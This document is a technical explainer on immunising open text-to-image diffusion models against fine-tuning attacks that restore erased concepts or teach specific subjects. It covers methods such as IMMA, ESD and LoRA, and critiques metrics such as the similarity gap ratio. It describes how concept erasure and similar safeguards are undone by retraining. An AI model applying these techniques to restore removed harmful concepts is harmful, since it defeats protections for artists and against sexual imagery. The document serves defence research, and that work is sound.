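# Testing whether immunised models resist re-learning and personalisation attacks

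## What an immunised model is and what the two attacks try to do

An immunised model is an AI model whose developers altered its weights before release to make it hard to fine-tune on a chosen harmful concept or task. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what a model produces. Fine-tuning is additional training on new examples, and is usually short. Once a developer publishes the weights, anybody with a suitable graphics card can fine-tune them, and people have fine-tuned image generators to make sexual images and to imitate artists without their consent. Licences forbid such uses but don't prevent them, so immunisation tries to build the obstacle into the weights themselves. Zheng and Yeh (2023) proposed it for text-to-image models in *IMMA*, and most direct tests have used image generators, although researchers have developed similar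 ideas for language models.

Researchers usually test immunised models with two attacks. In a re-learning attack, the attacker trains the model to again produce a concept that its developers removed, such as an artist's style. In a personalisation attack, the attacker uses a few photographs to teach the model a specific new subject, such as one person or one handbag. Why these attacks work, and where a defence might interfere with them, depends on how the models turn text into pictures.

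### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned image, at a strength that varies from one example to the next, and the network has to predict the added noise from the noisy image and the caption. The training procedure then nudges the weights to make the prediction error smaller. Zheng and Yeh write this error, the loss, as

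$$L(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{c};\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,\mathbf{c},t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $\mathbf{c}$ a numerical encoding of the caption, $\theta$ the weights, $t$ a time step that sets the strength of the noise, $\mathbf{x}_t$ the noised image, $\epsilon$ the noise that went in, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction and $w_t$ a weighting for each time step. Both attacks push this one quantity down for a harmful concept, and immunisation tries to keep it up.

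Stable Diffusion, the open model in most of these experiments, is a latent diffusion model. An encoder compresses the image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent. Both noising and denoising happen in the latent, and a decoder then turns the finished latent back into pixels.

To use the trained model, a person types a prompt. A text encoder splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and processes these vectors into the encoding $\mathbf{c}$. Generation starts from pure noise, and the network predicts and removes noise over many steps until a picture is left. At each step the software usually computes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and overshoots in the direction of the difference:

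$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,\mathbf{c},t)-\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,t)\right],\quad \alpha>1$$

The name for this is classifier-free guidance, and one of the main erasure methods amounts to running it backwards.

The prompt affects the image through the cross-attention layers. In each layer, two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn a token's text embedding $c_i$ into a key $W_kc_i$ and a value $W_vc_i$. Each location in the partly generated image has a query, and where the query matches a token's key, the layer mixes in that token's value. Roughly, the keys determine where in the image a word matters, and the values determine what it contributes there. Cross-attention makes up about 5% of the model's parameters, but erasure methods, attacks and IMMA all target it.

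### Erasing a concept

The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored unsafe images, but the code was public, so users could switch the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark for inappropriate content. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so retraining took a lot of compute and reduced the number of such images by only about half.

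Concept erasure edits the finished model instead. The method in that paper, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs nothing but the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, makes two noise predictions, one given the name $c$ and one given no prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the name pulls the picture. ESD then trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$, to go the other way whenever the prompt contains the name:

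$$\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\mathbf{x}_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\mathbf{x}_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\mathbf{x}_t,t)\right]$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. The ESD-x variant fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, so it removes a style only when the prompt mentions it. The ESD-u variant fine-tunes the other layers and removes the concept whether or not the prompt names it. This suits nudity, since many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it. Because ESD-u makes a broader edit, using it to erase Van Gogh's style also removes some features of that style from other painters' styles.

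Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with training altogether. Their method, UCE, treats erasure as a least-squares problem on $W_k$ and $W_v$. The editor draws up a set $E$ of concepts to erase and chooses a harmless substitute for each (for the painter Kelly McKernan, the plain word "art"). UCE then solves for a new matrix $W$ that gives the painter's name the output $v_i^*$ which the old matrix gave the substitute, while the concepts in a second set $P$ keep their old outputs:

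$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

This problem has an exact solution, and the whole edit takes less than a minute. Image quality held up with 100 artists erased at once but collapsed at 500.

Both methods date from the time of Stable Diffusion 1, and researchers still use them as points of comparison, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). UCE is easier to apply to newer models than ESD. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) states that ESD is fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, whose sampler lacks the predictable denoising path that ESD relies on. That seems right for the original method but too strong for the general approach, because *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss adapted to flow-matching models, a newer family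 that predicts a velocity leading from noise to image rather than the noise itself. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent ESD. That is fair for someone looking for a filter to switch off, but wrong for someone willing to train the model, since Zheng and Yeh restored ESD-erased concepts with a few passes over a small set of images. This is not very surprising, because UCE changes only how the model maps a name to a picture and ESD-x changes little more, so most of what the network needs to draw the concept probably survives the edit.

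### Four methods of adaptation

Adaptation is any further training that teaches a released model new content. The adaptation methods common in immunisation tests differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

Textual Inversion changes the least. The method, introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), takes three to five pictures of a subject, adds a made-up word $S_*$ to the vocabulary, and searches for the single embedding vector that gives the lowest diffusion loss on those pictures under captions like "A photo of $S_*$". The image network and the text encoder stay frozen, so the method can only find something the model can already generate that resembles the subject.

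*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same handful of pictures but retrains all layers of the network. Its captions pair a rare token with an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog", so that training can build on what the model already associates with dogs. Training only on these pictures would make the model start to draw every dog as the one in the pictures, so a second loss term trains it at the same time on ordinary dogs that the original model generated. Training takes about five minutes on one data-centre graphics chip. Some later versions of DreamBooth retrain only some of the weights, so knowing that an attacker used DreamBooth is not enough to tell how much of the model they changed.

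Those extra weights produce a closer likeness. Ruiz and colleagues compared the two methods on DINO, a measure of visual similarity on which real photographs of the same subject score 0.774. DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion scored 0.668 and Textual Inversion 0.569. Textual Inversion is therefore the weaker attack, and a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable to DreamBooth.

Custom Diffusion sits between them. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, first fine-tuned a whole network and measured which weights moved. The cross-attention layers moved far more than the rest. They therefore train only the key and value matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, plus one new token embedding, which comes to about 3% of the model. The results were on par with DreamBooth's, and the saved file took up 75 megabytes instead of three gigabytes. (These are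 the same two matrices that UCE rewrites to erase a concept.)

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add a trainable correction to it:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA restricts the form of the weight change but not what the model can be trained to learn, so people combine it with other methods. For example, "DreamBooth LoRA" applies DreamBooth's training through low-rank corrections to the cross-attention layers. LoRA is not inherently a weak attack, because it approaches full fine-tuning as $r$ grows if the attacker applies it to every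 matrix.

### What the attacker starts with

Every immunisation has a target concept, which the defender wants to keep out of the model. The other concepts are all the harmless ones, which the model should continue to generate and still be able to learn.

In a re-learning attack, the attacker starts with a model that could produce the target concept until its developers erased that concept. The concept's name is still in the vocabulary, and the network still carries the effects of its original training on the concept. The attacker then trains the model on a small set of example images, typically with LoRA. Zheng and Yeh generated the images for their tests with the original, unerased Stable Diffusion. This is convenient for testing, but an attacker who had the unerased model would not need to re-learn the concept. The attack is therefore a real threat only when the unerased model is not in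 circulation.

A personalisation attack starts from an ordinary pre-trained model with nothing erased. The attacker uses a few photographs of one particular thing to teach the model to draw it in response to an invented word. The model can already draw cars and faces in general, but not the particular car or face in the photographs. The developers must therefore stop the model from learning something it does not yet contain. To do this with IMMA, they need pictures of that thing in advance, so a private person who wanted protection would have to give the developers their photographs before the model is released.

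The starting score is how well the model produces the target concept before the attack. It is low for both attacks, but for personalisation it may not be near zero, because a generic red car already looks somewhat like the red car in the photographs.

Against either attack, the developers have to immunise the model before they publish its weights, because they have no control over it afterwards. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out this threat model for language models. In its white-box setting, the attacker has the complete model and can change its architecture, its loss function or the way it generates output. An attacker who steals the weights has the same access as one who downloads an open release. A company that offers fine-tuning only through its own paid interface is in a better position to defend its model, because every training run goes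 through that interface.

The white-box attacker doesn't need stealth, unlike someone who plants a hidden trigger in a model before release. The constraint is the attack budget, meaning the training steps, data, computing power and tuning attempts available to the attacker. Rosati and colleagues assume the attacker has enough data to do real harm but too little computing power to train a comparable model from scratch. No change to the released weights would help against an attacker who could. Their framework covers supervised fine-tuning, which is training on pairs of prompts and desired outputs, but not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights.

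### How IMMA works

IMMA (Immunizing text-to-image Models against Malicious Adaptation) simulates the attack while it builds the defence. The defender supplies images of the target concept $c$ and picks an adaptation method, whose training loss is $L$. IMMA then works on two nested problems:

$$\text{attack:}\quad \hat\phi(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\,L(X_1,c;\theta,\phi)$$

$$\text{defence:}\quad \max_{\theta_S}\,L\big(X_2,c;\theta,\hat\phi(\theta)\big)$$

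Here $\phi$ denotes whatever parameters the attack trains, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, of which the defender changes only a subset $\theta_S$. The attack finds the $\phi$ that lowers the loss on the target concept, written $\hat\phi(\theta)$ because it depends on the current model. The defence changes $\theta_S$ so that this loss stays high even after the attack. The attack and the defence use separately drawn batches of images, $X_1$ and $X_2$.

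Suppose the simulated attack is Textual Inversion, so that $\phi$ is a single word vector. One round of IMMA then goes as follows.

1. Draw two batches of images of the target concept.
2. Inner step: shift the word vector so that the model fits the first batch better.
3. Outer step: shift the cross-attention weights so that the second batch fits badly, even with the improved vector.

Over many rounds, the weights move towards a starting point from which the attack makes poor progress. This reverses the goal of meta-learning methods such as MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which look for starting weights from which further training is fast.

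Following the formula exactly would require a complete attack before every outer step, which would take far too much computation, so Zheng and Yeh take a single gradient step instead. One step from a fresh start would simulate a weak attacker, so they carry $\phi$ over from round to round, and the simulated attack improves as immunisation proceeds. Some attacks, such as DreamBooth, train weights that the defender is also changing. For these, they copy the attacker's updated values into $\theta$ before the outer step. When they left out either the carrying over or the copying, the attack learned the target concept. They also tried dropping the inner step and simply raising the loss on the target, but this ruined the model, which then produced poor images when they adapted it to an unrelated concept. The full procedure takes about six minutes on one graphics card when immunising against re-learning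 with LoRA.

Tools such as Glaze and MIST, by contrast, protect the images rather than the model. Artists use them to add faint noise to their pictures before publishing them, to disrupt fine-tuning on them. This leaves the work to artists rather than to whoever releases the model's weights.

IMMA's weaknesses follow fairly directly from how it is built. Zheng and Yeh (2024) themselves point out two in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*. The defender has to know the adaptation method in advance, and IMMA handles only one concept at a time. Their successor method, MIMA, adapts a copy of the model to each of several concepts, merges the copies, and raises the loss of the merged model. With MIMA, the defender does not need to know which adaptation method the attacker will use.

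*GIFT* (2025), which presents a later immunisation method, argues that a model can have a high loss on a concept and still hold information about it in its intermediate layers, from which further training may bring the concept back. The method therefore adds a second term intended to destroy that information. When IMMA approximates the attack with a single gradient step, its formula also does not guarantee that the loss will still be high after a thousand real steps, and longer attacks often succeed.

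### What immunisation has to achieve

Rosati and colleagues break the goal into four conditions. They wrote the conditions for language models, but these also apply to image generators with little change.

The first is resistance. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness $f$ and a highest acceptable level, call it $\tau$. An immunised model $M^*$ has strong resistance if no amount of training on harmful data takes it past that level:

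$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]},D_{\text{harmful}})\le\tau\quad\text{for all } t$$

where $t$ counts the attacker's training steps. Weak resistance means that the attacker does get past $\tau$, but only after so many steps that the attempt costs more than the budget allows. Rosati and colleagues apply the condition both to learning a brand-new harmful task and to undoing a safeguard, which matches personalisation and re-learning rather well. They also take it for granted that the model does badly at the harmful task to begin with, so a low starting score is a precondition and no evidence of resistance.

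Resistance alone is easy to achieve, since a model that outputs only static resists every attack. An immunised model should therefore also be stable, meaning that before any attack it does about as well on harmless tasks as the original model did. An image generator, for example, should still generate other concepts correctly.

Trainability means that a user who fine-tunes the immunised model on something harmless should reach about the same result, in about the same number of steps, as with the original. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They still recommend it, because people with innocent purposes would otherwise try to undo the defence. The condition hardly seems optional for image generators, since many people want an open model specifically to personalise it.

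Immunisation must generalise because the defender will not have the attacker's data. Within a domain, a model immunised on some examples should resist training on others of the same kind, such as different paintings by the same artist. Generalising across domains is harder, and Rosati and colleagues leave open how much one can realistically expect. Zheng and Yeh tested generalisation within a domain by attacking erased models with images they had not used for immunisation. In the personalisation tests, they gave the attacker a different invented word, since a real defender could not know which word the attacker would pick.

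The conditions still leave much for the tester to decide. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, wrote that a precise definition of an immunised model was still missing, and offered one for linear models based on how fast training converges. Testers of image generators usually take a more practical approach, running the same attack on the immunised model and on a control model (the same model without immunisation) and scoring the gap between them. This gap is evidence about weak resistance at one chosen budget. It includes no threshold $\tau$, so even when the gap is large, the immunised model may still produce the target concept well enough for the attacker's purposes.

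## How the gap between a protected and an unprotected model is calculated

A test of immunisation uses three sets of pictures: reference images of the target concept, pictures the control model generated after the attack, and pictures the immunised model generated after the same attack. The tester needs a way to score how well a picture shows the target concept and a formula for comparing the two models' scores. Both choices greatly affect the result. In one IMMA experiment, the immunised models scored 11% lower than the control models on one measure and 95% lower on another.

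### Similarity to the reference images

Zheng and Yeh compare generated pictures with the references in three ways, each of which relies on an existing neural network.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images position by position. A network trained to recognise objects computes features for each small region of both images, and LPIPS adds up the differences. A lower value means the images are more alike. Zheng and Yeh report one minus LPIPS, so that a higher value means more similar images for all three scores. LPIPS works well for comparing a picture with a blurred or compressed copy of itself. It is less suitable when a handbag stands on a beach in one picture and on a table in the other. Zheng and Yeh leave it out of their personalisation tests.

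CLIP and DINO each reduce a whole image to one vector. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the tester averages it over every pairing of a reference image with a generated one. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026), which presents a personalisation method, defines both scores this way. In symbols,

$$S=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\cos(r_i,g_j)$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the vectors of the $n$ reference images and $g_1,\dots,g_m$ those of the $m$ generated images.

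CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, so its vectors mainly capture what a caption would mention, such as a dog on a beach. Two dogs of the same breed may get nearly identical CLIP vectors. DINO was trained on images alone, and its vectors keep more of the visual detail that distinguishes one dog from another. Both scores cover the whole picture, including the background, so some researchers cut out the foreground object before scoring it, according to the survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025). A model that merely copies its training images also scores very well on both. *Diffu-LoRA* recommends reading them alongside a third score, the CLIP similarity between the picture and its prompt, which drops when a model reproduces the references instead of following the prompt.

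Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the scores fall in a narrower range. CLIP's image vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even two unrelated pictures score well above zero. In the DreamBooth experiments, real photographs of the same subject reached only 0.774 on DINO when compared with each other.

*DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the size of a gap can depend on the metric. Trained annotators rated how well seven personalisation methods preserved the subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average human rating ranged from 0.316 for Textual Inversion to 0.755 for IP-Adapter-Plus, a method that feeds the reference image into the generator without fine-tuning. The CLIP scores for the same two methods were 0.726 and 0.917. Textual Inversion therefore scored 58% lower than IP-Adapter-Plus by human rating and 21% lower by CLIP. By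 DINO, it scored 48% lower.

### Counting recognisable pictures

A classifier gives a more concrete measure. Zheng and Yeh use ResNet50, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They generate 500 pictures from a prompt such as "a parachute" and report the percentage that ResNet50 labels as a parachute. The lowest possible score is close to zero, because ResNet50 rarely labels a picture of something else as a parachute.

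A classifier can recognise only the categories it was trained on. ImageNet, for example, has a category for parachutes but none for a particular person's handbag. The classifier also accepts any parachute, whatever its colour or shape. It is therefore suitable for measuring a re-learning attack, where the attacker wants the general category back, but it cannot show whether a model has learned a specific subject.

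For sexual content, the usual tool is a detector that marks exposed body parts. Zheng and Yeh ran one called NudeNet on 4,703 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from a benchmark of unsafe prompts. It marked 454 body parts in 351 images. ESD's developers counted 796 such images from the same version of the model. Different detector settings or random variation between generated images may explain the difference. Either way, comparing counts across papers makes little sense. Counts for a control model and an immunised model in one experiment are comparable if the detector and its threshold stay the same.

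*Patronus* (2025), which presents another defence for image generators, uses a classifier that labels each picture safe or unsafe. It also reports the fine-tuned model's loss on test data, which shows how far the attacker's training got. This loss is close to the quantity IMMA tries to keep high, but it does not measure how recognisable the pictures are, so it is better as a supplement than as the main result.

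### From two scores to one gap

Zheng and Yeh turn two similarity scores into a similarity gap ratio (SGR). Let $\mathbf x_r$ be the reference images, $\mathbf x_A$ the attacked control model's pictures, $\mathbf x_I$ the attacked immunised model's pictures, and $M$ the chosen similarity score. Then

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{M(\mathbf x_r,\mathbf x_A)-M(\mathbf x_r,\mathbf x_I)}{M(\mathbf x_r,\mathbf x_A)}$$

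The gap is the percentage by which the immunised model's similarity score falls below the control model's. A gap of 0% means immunisation made no difference, and a gap of 100% would mean the immunised model's pictures had zero similarity to the references. CLIP scores practically never fall that low.

SGR can also be negative. When Zheng and Yeh used DreamBooth to teach models a particular chair and a particular lighthouse, the SGR measured with CLIP was −8.6% for the chair and −1.2% for the lighthouse. They looked at the pictures and found that DreamBooth had failed on the control models too. If the attack fails on both models, the gap between them is not evidence for or against the defence, so the control's own score is the first thing to check.

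For a model immunised against several concepts, Zheng and Yeh take the mean similarity gap ratio (MSGR) over the set $C$ of target concepts:

$$\text{MSGR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{n=1}^{|C|}\frac{M(\mathbf x_r^{n},\mathbf x_A^{n})-M(\mathbf x_r^{n},\mathbf x_I^{n})}{M(\mathbf x_r^{n},\mathbf x_A^{n})}$$

(The printed formula has the control's pictures in both terms of the numerator, which would always give zero and is clearly a misprint.)

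An average gap across concepts can hide one that the defence failed to protect. Gaps of 30%, 30% and 0% average 20%, even though the third concept is unprotected. The personalisation results reported for MIMA, the multi-concept successor to IMMA, are also averaged over four adaptation methods. A real attacker could try all four and keep the best result.

### Ten erased objects, measured in every way

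Zheng and Yeh report both similarity and accuracy for IMMA's object experiment, so the two measures can be compared directly. For each of ten ImageNet objects, they started with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased that object. They immunised each erased model using 20 pictures, then attacked the immunised model and its control with LoRA, training on 20 other pictures. The accuracies below are from three epochs (passes over the training pictures) of LoRA. Full training runs lasted 20 epochs, so the similarity figures may come from a later point in the attack.

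The table shows five of the ten objects and the average of all ten. All values are percentages. The accuracies and SGR values come from Zheng and Yeh, and the two columns between them are calculated from the accuracies.

| Object | Accuracy: erased model before attack | Accuracy: control after attack | Accuracy: immunised after attack | Gap ratio on accuracy | Recovered share | SGR (CLIP) | SGR (DINO) | SGR (LPIPS) |
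|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 90 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 40.8 | 7.6 | 81 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| Church | 5.6 | 73.4 | 11.8 | 84 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| French horn | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 8 | 30 | 7 |
| Parachute | 2.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −2 | 19 | 69 | 51 |
| Average of ten | 1.3 | 45.5 | 2.2 | 95 | 2 | 11 | 42 | 23 |

(For LPIPS, the running text of the paper gives an average of 21.84%, the same figure as for its experiment on artistic styles. The ten values in its table average 23.5%.)

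By accuracy, the result is clear. Erasure had left almost nothing recognisable, three epochs of LoRA brought the objects back in nearly half of the control models' pictures, and the immunised models stayed about where they had started. Applying the SGR formula to accuracy gives

$$\frac{45.5-2.2}{45.5}\approx 95\%$$

The same formula gives only 11% with CLIP. Most of this difference comes from the scales starting at different points. Subtracting the starting score makes this clearer.

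The recovered share is the immunised model's rise above the starting score, divided by the control model's rise under the same attack. With $M_0$ for the starting score, $M_A$ for the control after the attack and $M_I$ for the immunised model after the attack,

$$R=\frac{M_I-M_0}{M_A-M_0}$$

For the ten objects this is $(2.2-1.3)/(45.5-1.3)$, or about 2%. The attack recovered about a fiftieth of what it recovered on the control models. A little algebra connects the two measures:

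$$\text{SGR}=(1-R)\left(1-\frac{M_0}{M_A}\right)$$

A perfect defence has $R=0$, so the highest SGR it can reach is $1-M_0/M_A$. With accuracy, this maximum was 97% because the starting score was so low. With CLIP, it is far lower. Suppose a control model scores 0.65 before the attack, when its pictures do not show the target at all, and 0.75 after it. Even a perfect defence gets an SGR of 13%, so 11% would be close to the maximum. But if the starting score was 0.50, the maximum is 33%, and an SGR of 11% means that the attack recovered about two thirds of what it recovered on the control. An SGR based on CLIP is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the starting score. The recovered share avoids this problem because any fixed amount that CLIP adds to every score cancels out in both subtractions.

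The recovered share can mislead because the starting accuracies in this experiment come from the erased models before immunisation, and immunisation may itself change how often the target appears. This is probably why the recovered share for the parachute is slightly negative. The erased model produced a few recognisable parachutes before the attack, while the immunised model produced none after it. The recovered share also becomes unstable when the control model's accuracy has barely risen.

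The cassette player shows both this instability and the general problem with ratios. Its accuracy after the attack was 2.0% on the control (10 of 500 pictures) and 0.2% on the immunised model (1 of 500). The gap ratio is 90%, better than for the garbage truck or the church, even though the attack seemed to recover very little on the control. One more recognisable picture from the immunised model would lower the gap ratio to 80% and raise the recovered share from 0% to 11%. The low accuracy may not even mean that the attack failed, since ResNet50 may be bad at recognising the cassette players that Stable Diffusion draws.

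Like accuracy, the similarity scores show that IMMA had an effect on average, but I would not rely on any one of them to tell which object IMMA protected best. The LPIPS gap is larger for the cassette player (12%) than for the French horn (7%), even though the French horn is one of the clearest successes in the table, with an accuracy of 80.2% on the control and 0.4% on the immunised model. DINO puts these two in a sensible order, but its gap for the church (14%) is close to its gap for the cassette player (12%), while the accuracy gap was 62 percentage points for the church and less than two for the cassette player.

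### What the defence costs

A model that outputs only static would get the highest possible SGR and a recovered share of about zero, because nothing it produces resembles the target. A tester who looks only at the target concept cannot tell this broken model from one that really resists. CLIP scores might not reveal the damage either. *DIA* (2025), a paper on protecting images against AI editing, warns that severely distorted pictures can still get high CLIP scores for their match to a prompt.

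For each immunised model, Zheng and Yeh also measured accuracy on the nine objects that were not its target. Average accuracy on these objects fell from 70.6% for the erased models to 49.3% after IMMA, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The worst case was the model immunised against garbage trucks, whose accuracy on the other objects fell from 63.8% to 25.5%.

Accuracy on the other objects fell by about 30%, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the model, but general damage of this size accounts for only part of the effect on the targets. If immunisation had hurt the targets only as much, the attack should still have brought them to an accuracy of about 32%, but they reached only 2.2%. This suggests that IMMA is doing something specific to the target, although the estimate is rough because re-learning might be more sensitive to damage than ordinary generation is.

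MIMA did much better in a similar test on models from which UCE had erased three objects. Average accuracy on the targets was 1.93% after erasure, 39.0% after the attack on the control and 1.42% after the attack on the immunised model. Accuracy on the other objects fell only from 81.7% to 77.1%. MIMA (96%) and IMMA (95%) look equally good if judged only by the gap on the target, but the tests used different erased models and different numbers of targets, so the results are not directly comparable.

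A defence can be more useful even if its gap on the target is smaller. *GIFT* reports tests on 26 objects in which its target similarity scores generally fell between those of the undefended model and IMMA, making it the weaker defence by SGR. On safe concepts, its scores were close to the undefended model's, while IMMA's were much lower. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how recognisable the target still is, which a relative gap does not measure.

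Accuracy on other objects shows whether the model can still generate them. For personalisation, the more important matter is whether an innocent user can still teach the model something new. Zheng and Yeh propose the relative similarity gap ratio (RSGR) for this. They run the same adaptation for the target concept and for other concepts, on both the control and the immunised model, and compute

$$\text{RSGR}=\frac{M(\mathbf x_A^{o},\mathbf x_I^{o})-M(\mathbf x_A,\mathbf x_I)}{M(\mathbf x_A^{o},\mathbf x_I^{o})}$$

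where the superscript $o$ marks pictures of the other concepts. (The similarly named relative immunisation ratio is a different measure, from the mathematical analysis of linear models.) Each $M$ compares the two models' pictures with each other. If immunisation leaves other concepts alone, the models should produce similar pictures of them, and the first term should be high. If it blocks the target, the models should produce different pictures of that, and the second term should be low.

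A positive RSGR therefore means that immunisation changed the target more than it changed the other concepts. Zheng and Yeh read it as evidence that IMMA does not hurt the model's ability to learn other concepts, but a positive RSGR is not enough to show this. If the similarity between the two models is 0.9 for other concepts and 0.6 for the target, the RSGR is 33%. It is also 33% if the similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, when learning of the other concepts may have suffered badly. Reporting $M(\mathbf x_A^{o},\mathbf x_I^{o})$ separately would help, but comparing the immunised model's pictures of other concepts directly with their reference photographs would be better.

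The target term also has a problem, because two pictures can look different and both show the target well. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) makes this criticism of research on protecting individual images from AI editing. Testers in that field usually count a large difference between the protected and unprotected results as success, but the editing model may have carried out the malicious edit in both cases. Random noise at the start of generation adds to the difference, since even a single model draws the same prompt differently each time.

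The multi-concept version, MRSGR, averages the similarities first and takes the ratio afterwards:

$$\text{MRSGR}=\frac{\bar M_{\text{other}}-\bar M_{\text{target}}}{\bar M_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\bar M_{\text{other}}$ and $\bar M_{\text{target}}$ are the mean similarities between the two models' pictures of other concepts and of target concepts. This measure is a ratio of averages, whereas MSGR is an average of ratios, but it has the same limitations as RSGR. The separate averages can show damage that the ratio hides. For example, Zheng and Yeh found that applying IMMA to a car, a castle and a guitar in succession made the two models' pictures less alike for both the targets and other concepts, and they concluded that this was not a promising way to protect several concepts.

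### How well the scores match human judgement

Zheng and Yeh also asked 30 people to compare the models' outputs. In each comparison, participants saw four reference images and two generated pictures, one from a control model and one from an immunised model, and chose the picture that was better in quality and closer to the references. The comparisons covered re-learned artistic styles and personalised subjects, but not the ten ImageNet objects. All 30 chose the control model's picture in every comparison. Another study used the same format, but the protected picture came from a model trained on images treated with the noise tool MIST. A majority in that study preferred the unprotected picture for seven of ten subjects.

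Unanimity on this scale is good evidence that IMMA makes a visible difference, but it shows little about the size of that difference, because a participant who must choose one of two pictures gives the same answer whether the other is slightly worse or completely unrelated. An immunised model could imitate Picasso well and still lose every comparison to a control that imitates him better. The instructions also combined quality and similarity, so a blurry but recognisable picture would lose to a sharp one. These answers don't show whether the immunised model's pictures would still have been good enough for an attacker.

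Ratings would be more informative. Peng and colleagues had at least two people rate each picture from 0 to 4, and in *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026), participants gave separate marks from 0 to 10 for how well the pictures preserved the subject and followed the prompt. An immunisation study could also collect ratings, and include real photographs and unrelated pictures to show how raters use the top and bottom of the scale.

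Because human ratings are expensive, most testers rely on CLIP and DINO, and several groups have checked how well these agree with people. Peng and colleagues found that, averaged over seven methods, DINO's correlation with human ratings was 51% as high as the correlation between two humans, and CLIP's was 61% as high. These averages somewhat understate the agreement for immunisation tests, because they include methods that use reference images without fine-tuning, which have lower scores. For the attacks in the IMMA experiments (Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and DreamBooth LoRA), the averages are about 77% for DINO and 80% for CLIP. Older figures in *VIEScore* (2023) are less encouraging, with DINO's correlation with human judgement at 0.65 for Textual Inversion, 0.42 for DreamBooth and 0.23 for DreamBooth LoRA.

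*RefVNLI* (2025) tests whether a score can separate pictures that preserve the subject from pictures that don't, which is closer to what an immunisation researcher needs to know. It measures the probability that a faithful picture scores higher than an unfaithful one, so guessing gets 50%. On pictures of objects from *DreamBench++*, CLIP reached 76% and DINO 77%. On pictures of animals from another collection, ImagenHub, CLIP reached 64% and DINO 82%. With two subjects in one picture, both were at or near chance.

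Automatic scores still often disagree with people about images from newer generators. *MIBE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve such scores with human choices between pairs of pictures containing two to eight subjects. The best score, DINO, agreed with people 63.6% of the time on the main set of generators, while the paper's own evaluator, trained for this task, reached 84.7%. Scenes with several subjects are harder to judge than the single objects in most immunisation tests, so DINO's low figure does not apply directly to those tests.

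Training on human judgements also improves LPIPS. *CLPIPS* (2026) fine-tuned it on people's similarity rankings, and the fine-tuned version agreed with human rankings better than the standard one. There is less evidence for artistic styles. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.4 between CLIP scores and people's ratings of how well AI-made artworks matched their prompts, compared with about 0.7 between one person's ratings and another's. However, SGR compares pictures with each other, not with text as that study did.

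Personalisation is the hardest case because the attacker wants one particular subject. Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025) found in *Finer-Personalization Rank* that CLIP similarity was about 80% for all seven personalisation methods they tested, even where the specific subject had been lost. In one example, a generated zebra scored almost perfectly on CLIP and DINO despite having the wrong stripes.

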